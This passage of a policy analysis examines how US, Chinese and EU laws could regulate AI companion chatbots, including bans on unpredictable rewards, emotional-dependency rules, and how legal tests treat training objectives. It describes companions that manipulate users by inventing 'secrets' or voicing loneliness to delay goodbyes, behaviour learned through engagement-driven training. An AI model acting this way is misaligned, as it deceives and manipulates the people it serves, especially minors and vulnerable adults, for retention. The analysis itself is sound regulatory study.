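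Ten of the laws have extra rules for minors. They generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and techniques for maximising engagement, such as awarding points. Most apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages. Connecticut has the strictest law, which bars companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This standard is hard to meet because a language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough.

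Adults get little beyond the notice and the crisis protocol, though several laws also prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed therapists. The limits on engagement techniques don't protect adults, even a lonely 40-year-old who talks to a companion for six hours a day.

The laws also differ on which chatbots they cover. Most apply to systems that have humanlike traits and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five states, including Colorado, cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, whether or not anyone treats them as friends. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) interprets California's law as covering ChatGPT, because the law's exemption for productivity tools applies only to systems used for nothing else. The paper finds it unclear whether New York's 2025 law covers general chatbots like ChatGPT, which is a serious gap if most AI companionship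 happens on them.

### The ban on unpredictable rewards

One clause in these laws comes from the research on conditioning that also explains the appeal of slot machines. Psychologists distinguish rewards that arrive after an unpredictable time from rewards that arrive after an unpredictable number of actions. Slot machines give the second kind, because a player never knows how many spins the next win will take.

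Early versions of California's companion law, SB 243, required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". One analysis by the California Legislature called this a "variable reinforcement schedule". The same clause also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which is so broad that it could cover a chatbot asking "How was your day?"

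The clause was still in the bill in July 2025 but was gone from the 4 September version. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) notes that amendments had narrowed the bill significantly but doesn't explain why this clause was removed. It does record an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the clause restricted speech. Under the First Amendment, the state would have needed a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule, and the group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience.

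Josh Becker, who co-authored the bill, defended the amended version as a whole, saying that it avoided requirements that were technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing" (Bellan, 2025, *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*). Few people seem to have fought for the clause. Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over the September amendments, but in its letter it objected to other losses, including weaker notices and the removal of independent audits (Haworth, 2025, *SB 243*). The free speech objection is the most likely reason for the change, though the evidence is circumstantial.

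Colorado's version is much narrower. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) barred companies from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage more engagement. The House's amended bill of April 2026 kept this wording and extended it to minors who hold an account. The legislature passed the bill in May, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

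The clause appears to have survived. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), an analysis by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes Colorado's bill as prohibiting such rewards, but it cites the April text rather than the signed act.

### Points, badges and changing warmth

Colorado's clause plainly covers an app that awards a teenager 50 points or a badge after a random number of messages, if the company intends the reward to increase use. It doesn't seem to cover the in-app currency that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users for opening the app each day, because that reward is predictable. Linky's random card draws are a harder case because the user decides when to draw but can't predict when a rare card will appear. A court could reasonably treat the rare cards as unpredictable rewards.

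A companion's affection can also be unpredictable. Suppose a companion answers most of a teenager's messages coolly but answers one in five, chosen at random, with a declaration of love. The teenager may keep writing in the hope of another, much as a player buys another loot box.

There is some support for treating a companion's expressions of emotion as a reward. *Companion chatbots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, read that state's draft clause as covering "emotional cues", such as an unprompted "I miss you". ITIF, which would prefer parental controls to Colorado's clause, lists among harmful uses of virtual rewards a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in.

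But Colorado's wording makes this reading difficult. California's draft referred only to "rewards", whereas Colorado's wording is "points or similar rewards", and a kind sentence is not much like a point. Colorado also has a separate clause on emotional dependence, which suggests that its legislators did not expect the rewards clause to cover emotions. The company must also intend the rewards to increase engagement. If a reward model has learned that occasional affection brings people back, perhaps nobody at the company chose that pattern. A prosecutor could reply that the company chose engagement as the goal and is responsible for the methods the model learned, but no court has ruled on that argument.

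Even if the clause did cover warmth, it would restrict only companions that were sometimes cool. A companion that declared its love in every message would comply, because the user could predict the reward. Warmth also varies in normal conversation between people, so an inspector would need a way to tell a manipulative pattern from an ordinary change of mood.

Colorado's dependence clause is more promising. As introduced, it covered a "statement that simulates emotional dependence". The enacted wording, which Tobey and colleagues quote, covers "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response" that simulates dependence or isolation from real-world support. "Optimizing" could describe what Chai did when it generated four replies and sent the one most likely to keep the user talking. But the clause applies only if the reply itself simulates dependence or isolation. The examples in the House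 version were claims to be human or sentient, romantic innuendo and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor, none of which concerns keeping someone in a conversation.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second companion law bans most expressions of affection by chatbots to minors, so it largely avoids the question of when affection counts as a reward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law's text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. It also may not flatter, make emotional appeals, offer what it presents as personal opinions, or ask about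 the user's feelings unprompted. The list also covers sexual content, the promotion of self-harm and encouragement to keep secrets.

The state doesn't have to prove that the company intended any of this, or that the affection followed a schedule. The table applies the three clauses to some techniques that companion apps use or could use. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and no court has tested them.

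| Technique used on a minor | Colorado: rewards | Colorado: dependence | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for opening the app each day | No | No | No |
| Points after a random number of messages | Yes, if meant to increase use | No | No |
| Unprompted "I miss you" | Unlikely | Probably | Yes |
| Affection that comes and goes | Unlikely | Depends on the words | Yes |
| "Before you go, want to hear a secret about your favourite band?" | No | Probably not | Probably not |

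The last row matters because, in the farewell experiments, replies that hinted at something the user would miss delayed people longest. A company can write such a hint without expressing emotion or claiming a relationship. New York's list also doesn't mention points. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, but only ones that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

One item on the list bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" and supersede the chatbot's safety guardrails. The wording is awkward because training or selection optimizes engagement, and a single output is only the result. The ban also seems to apply only where a guardrail exists, so a company that trains for engagement and has never set a guardrail against clingy goodbyes might not breach it.

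The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, except some single-purpose tools, such as those for customer service. A company has to withhold the unsafe features from every user in New York until it has established that the user is an adult. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Adults who decline an age check will therefore get the version meant for minors.

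The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company could lose a model this way because of how it got the data, but not because of what it trained the model to do.

New York's law has drawbacks. It bars a chatbot from using personal information a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The Forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. Because the law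 applies to what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, a single reply might violate it.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. Its members have an interest in a weaker law, but the allergy example suggests that the memory rule, at least, needs a safety exception.

### Colorado's draft rules and California's audits

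Colorado and California judge a company more by its precautions. On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules to clarify the state's chatbot law, along with rules on automated decisions. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the chatbot law did not require rules, but the office wanted companies to know what they had to do. The office invited comments until 26 October.

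The main uncertainty is what counts as a "reasonable measure" against simulated dependence. Under the proposal, according to Tobey and colleagues, the attorney general would consider which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company had tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed the problems it found and kept records. A company that tested its model's replies to goodbyes and ignored the results would therefore have a weak defense, but one that never thought to test them might escape notice unless the final rules specify what to test.

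The law also requires an annual report on crisis referrals and safeguards, and lets the attorney general ask for further figures on how well the safeguards work. The House version added that the section does not require a company to disclose trade secrets. If the enacted law has the same exception, a company could use it to withhold its training objective.

California dropped independent audits from SB 243 in September 2025 and restored them a year later in SB 1119. Companies must now assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa points out that a company can cite a documented process in its defence under California's law but not under New York's. New York's rule is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but California's auditors may learn much more about why a chatbot behaves as it does.

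### China's draft measures

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on humanlike AI services in December 2025. Unlike most of the American laws, the draft directly addressed how users leave a service and how much time they spend on it, and it covered adults as well as children. According to Asia Times, it required companies to provide a convenient way to exit and said they "shall not prevent users from voluntarily exiting". The service had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave through a button, a keyword or some other means.

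This rule is the most direct answer so far to manipulative goodbyes. If typing "I should go to bed" counts as asking to leave, a companion that replies "Already?" breaks the rule, whatever emotion it expresses and whether or not anyone designed it to reply that way. An inspector could easily test compliance by sending a few hundred goodbyes and counting how often the conversation stopped. It is harder to decide what counts as a request. Someone who writes "I should go to bed" may want to be talked out of it, and a companion that ended every such conversation at once would annoy many people.

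The draft also required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, compared with three hours for minors in California. Companies would have to assess how dependent users had become and intervene when they found signs of addiction. This would be hard to do well, because researchers disagree about how to measure dependence and companies would have to monitor intimate conversations to assess it.

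Another provision of the draft would bar companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. This is broader than anything in the American laws, because a design goal can include a training objective. A company could still say that its goal was satisfaction or retention, and that any dependence was a side effect. A final text could differ from the draft.

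### Enforcement under older laws

The best-known official actions against companion companies have relied on laws that are not specific to companions. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned Replika in 2023 because of the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and for having no effective way to check their ages. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into the handling of personal data during the development and training of Replika's model. Regulators can therefore use data protection law to examine how a companion is trained, though only with regard to data and not engagement.

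In September 2025, the US FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they made money from engagement and how they tested for harm to children. The orders were for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But the FTC can compel answers, so it could learn what outside researchers have had to guess from the chatbots' replies.

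State attorneys general have mostly focused on deception. Texas opened investigations into Meta and Character.AI over mental health claims that it said misled children. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that a chatbot had falsely presented itself as a licensed mental health professional. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, saying that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. States probably chose these cases partly because it is much easier to prove that a chatbot falsely claimed to hold a licence than that its design gradually made someone dependent.

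### Parental controls or a duty of care

ITIF argues that the new laws restrict too much. It proposes that parents turn on a "child flag" when they first set up a device, so that apps could recognise children without checking everyone's age. Parents could then limit a chatbot's rewards, flattery or hours of use to suit their child. ITIF points out that a general ban on rewards could also stop an educational companion from celebrating a good grade.

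Parental controls would avoid some of the problems with New York's law, including the age checks for adults. But they depend on parents knowing that their child uses a companion and understanding the settings, which was also the weakness of TikTok's controls. They also don't protect adults. Parents can't switch off a training objective, so at most the company can offer a setting that switches to a model trained differently.

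ITIF's defence of flattery is weaker. ITIF cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when they give bad advice, and concludes that users will probably be happiest with a chatbot that is both affirming and safe. That may be true, but people also enjoy loot boxes, so enjoyment alone does not show that a product is good for its users. People's preference for bad advice that sounds kind is a reason to worry about training chatbots on users' ratings.

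Fraser and colleagues think the laws restrict too little. They group the measures into "locks", such as age checks, and "blocks" on harmful content, and support both. But a companion can cause harm through a relationship that develops over months, even if a filter would catch none of its messages. Neither they nor ITIF expects much from notices that the chatbot is software, and ITIF says most users ignore them.

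New York's second law addresses part of this criticism, since it is meant to prevent a relationship from forming at all, but it covers only minors and works by regulating individual replies. Fraser and colleagues want the law to protect anyone whom circumstances have made vulnerable, such as an adult after a bereavement. They propose a general duty of care, which a company could not meet just by completing a checklist. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests.

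Such a duty could cover manipulative techniques that no legislator had thought of, including ones that a model learned in training. ITIF objects that similar duties in federal bills are so vague that companies would face expensive lawsuits and might block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to protect themselves. The risk is real, particularly for teenagers who have nobody else to ask. Fraser and colleagues also expect companies to demand a precise list of what the duty requires. They note that Britain originally planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules under that pressure.

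## The European proposals on addictive design and emotional dependency

In 2026, the European Commission proposed two laws that would apply to AI companions. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would protect minors, and the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), proposed on 11 November, would protect consumers of any age. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on both and can change them. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties.

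In May, the EU still had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. But general laws on consumer protection and AI already applied to companions, and the new proposals borrow heavily from those laws.

### Material distortion

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a general two-part test. A practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence", the care consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a "transactional decision" that the person would not otherwise have taken.

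Suppose an online shop falsely claims to have one coat left, and a customer buys it immediately instead of comparing prices. The false claim impaired the customer's judgement, buying the coat was a transactional decision, and without the claim the customer would have waited. An authority only has to show that the claim was likely to affect an average consumer in this way, without finding this customer.

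Suppose a user says "I should go to bed" and the companion responds by hinting at a secret. The farewell experiments give good evidence that people would have left sooner without such a hint. If the companion has no secret to tell, the hint is also deceptive. But the user has bought nothing, so staying may not be a transactional decision.

In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a laptop on special offer, that the term "transactional decision" covers decisions directly connected with a purchase, such as entering the shop. Someone chatting to a free companion may not be making any decision connected with a purchase. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) of the DFA would write into law the Commission's existing, non-binding view that continuing to use a service also counts.

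This matters because a company can profit from a user's time without selling that user anything. If consumer law covered only purchases, it would protect a companion's subscribers when they renew but not its free users when they try to leave. In its impact assessment, the Commission already counts lost time as a harm. It estimates that the DFA could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their time, or about €30 for each EU resident.

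Long conversations would not become unlawful in themselves. An authority would still have to show that the company had impaired the user's decision, and a companion does not impair that decision merely by being funny enough that people keep talking to it.

### The harm threshold in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the same idea of distortion, but prohibits it only when it causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour in this way through subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

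Most of the measured effects of companions fall below this threshold. A slightly delayed goodbye is not a significant harm, and mild sadness when a conversation ends probably isn't one either. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so months of lost sleep or gradual withdrawal from friends might qualify. But an authority would need evidence linking them to the companion's manipulation, and the research on long-term effects is still weak. Article 5 is better suited to a companion that urges a suicidal user to act on those thoughts.

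The word "purposefully" causes another problem, because a model may learn to discourage users from leaving without anyone having planned it. Under the preamble, a provider can break the rule without intending the harm, but it is debatable whether a learned behaviour is a purposeful technique. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, involved practical tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against companions because it is unclear which of their practices the article covers.

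### Emotional dependency in Article 14 of the KIDS Act

According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require companies to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. The article has no condition of significant harm. The same duties apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots", so a company would gain little by arguing that its product is not a companion, though that argument could matter a great deal under some of the American laws.

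The duties also apply to every user by default. A company can lift them only after establishing that someone is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). As in New York, adults who decline an age check would get the version for minors.

One advantage of default protection is that it doesn't depend on parents knowing what their children do. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI tools at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

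Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). The proposal's text is narrower than her description. Roeingh reads it as targeting design choices that turn companionship into dependency, while leaving companionship itself legal.

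The line between the two is hard to draw. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child, promises always to be there, and invites the child to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message looks harmless, but after several months the child may rely on the companion instead of on other people. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable. An inspector could test for these with scripted conversations, but would find it much harder to judge a companion that was merely kind and available every evening. The same design might also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

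#### Memory

Article 14 also restricts memory. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis based on them, in later ones. The proposal's preamble explains that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory also makes a companion feel like someone who knows the user.

New York's law has a similar rule, which might stop a chatbot from recalling a child's peanut allergy. The European version exempts information necessary for safety, which should cover the allergy as well as Roeingh's example of a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the evening before. But to use the exemption, the company would have to store at least parts of old conversations and decide what counts as safety. If a chatbot remembers a child's fear of going to school, it may be protecting the child or, quite possibly at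 the same time, deepening the child's attachment to it.

#### Risk assessment and training

Companies would have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards. Assessing the risks before release is difficult because dependency takes time to develop. A company that tested only single conversations would have missed the attachment that developed in the month-long British trial. Meta released eight versions of its chatbot characters in about ten months, so a four-week trial of each would have taken most of the time between releases. An experiment to find out whether a chatbot makes children dependent would also be hard to justify.

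Monitoring after release is therefore important, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from it. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A company that small can still run a companion app with a large number of users.

Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can produce the behaviour the article prohibits. The article partly closes this gap by covering "system behaviors", so a company couldn't excuse a clingy chatbot by saying that the behaviour emerged unintentionally from training. But an authority would have to notice the behaviour and show that it was likely to create dependency. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise retention would break no rule by doing so, and Article 14 does not expressly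 require the company to mention this in its risk assessment.

The KIDS Act is more specific about social media than about companions. Article 9 bars social media and video-sharing platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors, and its examples include mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose benefits. Article 9 doesn't cover companions, so offering minors a daily streak would be illegal on a video app, but on a companion app only if the streak helped simulate a relationship likely to create dependency.

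Authorities under the AI Act would supervise companions, while those under the Digital Services Act (DSA) would supervise social media. Galissaire warns that several laws could apply to the same feature, which would require close coordination.

### Manipulative interfaces under the Digital Fairness Act

The DFA would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording closely follows the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface. A companion company would have to comply even if it is too small for the DSA's main duties or its conversations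 are private.

An annex lists ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add others without new legislation. The ten include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions "nagging pop-ups", which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of windows that keep reappearing. But many users in the farewell experiments also had to repeat to a companion that they wanted to leave. If saying goodbye counts as a decision, a companion that pleads after each goodbye could break the rule on repeated attempts, and the authority would not have to prove any distortion.

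The proposal also changes how authorities assess vulnerable consumers. The 2005 directive covers people vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The DFA adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness, a common reason for using a companion, probably would not be grave enough.

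The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. Companies would have to comply twelve months after the law entered into force, which the blog considers short because so many would need to redesign their interfaces.

### Loot boxes

The DFA would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s and require publishers to disclose the odds and let every player disable them. Like Brazil's law, these rules would apply whether or not anyone can resell the prize. Games would also have to show the real-money value of items priced in virtual currency. Virtual currencies would be off for minors until a parent approved them, and games couldn't sell minors an advantage or faster progress.

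The option to disable loot boxes is the most unusual of these rules. It could help adults who know that they spend too much, whom published odds and a ban for minors do little to help. Its value would depend on how easily players could turn loot boxes back on. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC had gone much further and asked for a complete ban on paid loot boxes and on virtual currencies that players buy with money.

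The rules cover paid boxes, so they might not apply to random draws in the companion app Linky when users get them with currency earned by opening the app each day. Draws earned through daily visits may well do more to bring people back than draws bought with money.

### The right to switch features off

Article 17 of the DFA would require services to let users disable features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among the examples. According to Stanciuc, the duty covers features that companies design to encourage compulsive use and features that they could reasonably foresee having that effect. The second category matters for companions because a companion can have habits that nobody designed but whose effects the company can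 foresee.

A company can easily let users switch off streaks or notifications, but a switch for the way a companion talks would be harder to build. How hard depends on where the behaviour comes from. Chai's 2023 system prolonged conversations only through a separate selection step, which the company could have turned off for any user who asked. A company that has trained the same behaviour into the chatbot itself would need a second model, or instructions that reliably suppress it. Users would also find it hard to check whether the switch worked.

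The four European provisions differ mainly in what an authority would have to show:

| Provision | Status | Who is covered | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Everyone | Manipulation or exploitation, material distortion, and actual or likely significant harm |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Minors, and users whose age the company has not established | A simulated relationship likely to create emotional dependency |
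| DFA, Article 10 | Proposal | All consumers | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort |
| DFA, Article 17 | Proposal | All consumers | A feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use and has no off switch |

### Whether the rules cover a chatbot's replies

The KIDS Act covers replies most clearly, since a system's behaviour includes what it writes. It is less certain that the DFA covers them. Its Article 10 applies to an "online interface", which the DSA defines as any software, including websites and apps. A companion app fits that definition, and a company that picks each reply by its predicted effect on the user is surely operating the interface.

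A company could object that the replies are the product, not a practice used to sell or supply it. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and nobody would call that an unfair commercial practice. This is a serious argument, but Article 17's mention of AI interactions weakens it, because the drafters evidently thought that an exchange with a chatbot could be a feature that encourages excessive use. The article covers only certain interactions, though, and whether a hint about a secret is one of them will depend on the final wording.

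The cliffhanger is also the same for every reader, whereas a companion can time its hint to the moment a particular user says goodbye. An authority would probably have its strongest case against hints timed this way, because they respond to a decision the user has just announced. It would have a much weaker case against a chatbot that asks friendly questions all evening.

### The dispute over "addictive design"

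In a statement from the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, calls addictive design a "made-up" category. He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He adds that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, then books and television might be addictive too. ITIF's earlier paper on chatbots and children also advised policymakers against an "addiction" narrative and against time limits.

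Grady is right about the diagnosis, and the trials of AI companions give no reason to think that most users are addicted. But Article 17 doesn't require proof of addiction. Weak clinical evidence is a good argument against banning a feature and a much weaker one against letting people turn it off, since those who enjoy it can leave it on.

The point about books is harder to answer, because "excessive" needs a standard. One possible standard compares how long people stay with how long they meant to stay. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, makes a similar objection to companies testing how to keep people online "beyond our intentions". Intentions are usually hard to observe, but companion users often state theirs when they say they have to go, so the standard would be easier to apply to a companion than to a video feed.

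EDRi objects that Article 17 does too little. Companies design and test these features, but users would have to find and use the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people blamed the law for the inconvenience. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable such features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. For minors, its 2025 guidelines under the DSA already recommend turning off streaks and autoplay by default, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

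In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to these features. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because it leaves out everyone who opposed EU action and people chose whether to respond. A better argument for opt-in is that most people leave default settings alone, and someone using a companion compulsively may be among the least likely to look for a way to make it less appealing.

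Under an opt-in rule, a new user's companion would start without the listed features, and the user could turn them on later. That seems reasonable for streaks and notifications, but applying it to conversation would require someone to define a neutral companion, and users who came for warmth might turn everything on right away. BEUC's work with Sciences Po points instead to the need for a clearer definition of the manipulative practices that lead to dependency. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, want the law to cover the full range of manipulative and addictive design in all digital services, because they expect companies that earn money from engagement to keep producing such designs.

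Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be illegal under Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices. Unless the final text makes clear that it could, a company could argue that anyone who kept using the product had chosen not to turn the feature off. The European Parliament may press for stricter rules. In November 2025 its members called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors and for urgent action on companion chatbots, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

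## Which legal tests could reach a training objective

Three hypothetical companies offer AI companions that behave the same way. When a user writes "I should go to bed", the companion often replies that it has been wanting to tell them something, although it has nothing to tell, and sometimes adds that it will be lonely. Most users stay a little longer.

Developer A trained its chatbot to keep the user talking, using a reward model that predicts whether the user will write again. Developer B wanted a pleasant companion and trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the chatbot became clingy. Developer C trained several versions on neutral judgements of helpfulness, gave each to a random group of users, and released the one with the best thirty-day retention. All three have users under 18, and all three say on their websites, "We don't train our companion to keep you talking."

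Nobody could tell these companies apart by reading the conversations. Some legal tests would nevertheless treat them differently.

### The tests applied

Few courts have ruled on companions, so most of these answers are predictions.

| Test | A: rewards continued talk | B: trains on ratings | C: keeps the version that retains most users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling classification | No | No | No |
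| Deception | Yes | Only for the invented secret, if at all | Probably |
| Unfairness | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Material distortion | Probably, if staying counts as a decision | Same as A | Same as A |
| Design defect | Possible, if someone is injured | Possible, but harder to prove | Possible, if someone is injured |
| Intent to increase engagement | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Foreseeable compulsive use or dependency | Probably | Arguable | Probably |

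Gambling law does not cover AI companions, because the user stakes nothing on a random result. This is true whatever the company trained the chatbot to do.

The deception test depends mostly on the statement on the website, which is false for A and true for B. C can say that it trained no version to keep people talking, but a reasonable reader would take the statement to mean that C doesn't select versions for this either. The invented secret might also count as deception by all three, though they could reply that users expect a fictional character to make things up. If A removed the statement from its website, the deception test would no longer apply to its training objective.

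Whether a practice is unfair depends on injury. If a million users each stayed 82 seconds longer every night, the delay measured in the farewell experiment, they would lose a combined 23,000 hours or so a night. But American regulators normally count financial loss and harm to health, and nobody has shown that they would accept lost time instead.

The European test of material distortion depends on whether the invented secret is likely to keep an average user in the chat, regardless of how the company came to send it. All three would escape liability if courts protected only decisions connected with a purchase.

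A user who claims a design defect has to show an injury and a safer alternative. A could have left out its reward model. C is in a more awkward position because it built and rejected real alternatives, and it has records of how much retention it would have lost with each. B has no such records, so an expert would have to explain how B could have collected ratings without rewarding clinginess. In Steigman's summary, Gordon-Tapiero supports liability and argues that the harms often result from deliberate design choices. B's clinging wasn't deliberate, but a product can be defective even if nobody intended it to be.

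A plainly intends to increase engagement. C probably does too, since it chose a version because it retained more users, although a statute that mentioned only "training" might not cover C. B wanted good ratings. A prosecutor could argue that B cared about ratings only because satisfied users come back, but that is true of most companies that ask customers for their opinion.

Compulsive use is foreseeable for A and C, since both select for continued use. For B, foreseeability depends on what a competent developer should know. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy and the published experiments on user ratings make B's ignorance harder to excuse than it would have been in 2022. Someone would still have to show that dependency was likely, and not just an occasional late night of use.

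### Intent, effect or a property of the product

Intent rules suit A well because its goal is written in its training code. An authority that obtains the code doesn't need a psychologist's evidence or proof that a user was harmed. Many people would also think it worse to hold users on purpose than by accident. But B's users lose as much sleep as A's, and an intent rule gives B a reason not to test how its chatbot answers a goodbye, since without testing B can truthfully say that it didn't mean to delay anyone.

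A legislature could reduce this problem by making companies liable for behavior they knowingly allow to continue. If a researcher sends B a report on its clinging goodbyes and B changes nothing, B has chosen to keep them. The law still wouldn't cover the months before the report unless it also required B to test for such behavior.

Effect rules treat the three developers alike, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect users, but effects are hard to prove. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026) suggests that Congress could fund long-term studies of chatbots' effects, and such studies would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of users become dependent on an ordinary companion within six months, and 6% on a clinging one. An experiment would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few outside researchers could recruit that many.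 The larger companies could, but they have little reason to volunteer the evidence needed to enforce an effect rule.

An effect rule also has to specify how many users must be affected. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports that a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law prohibiting social media designs that a platform should know cause "a user" to become addicted. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) says the judge reasoned that banning likes and comments because they addict some people burdens the speech of the many others. A threshold, such as a measurable rise in failed attempts to quit across all users, would answer part of this objection.

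Rules about a property of the product don't require proof of a motive or a victim, but the property has to be something that can be counted. An inspector could measure clinging goodbyes by counting how often a companion tries to delay a user who wants to leave. One app in the farewell study never did this, so a limit of, say, 5% of goodbyes is achievable. All three invented developers would probably exceed it.

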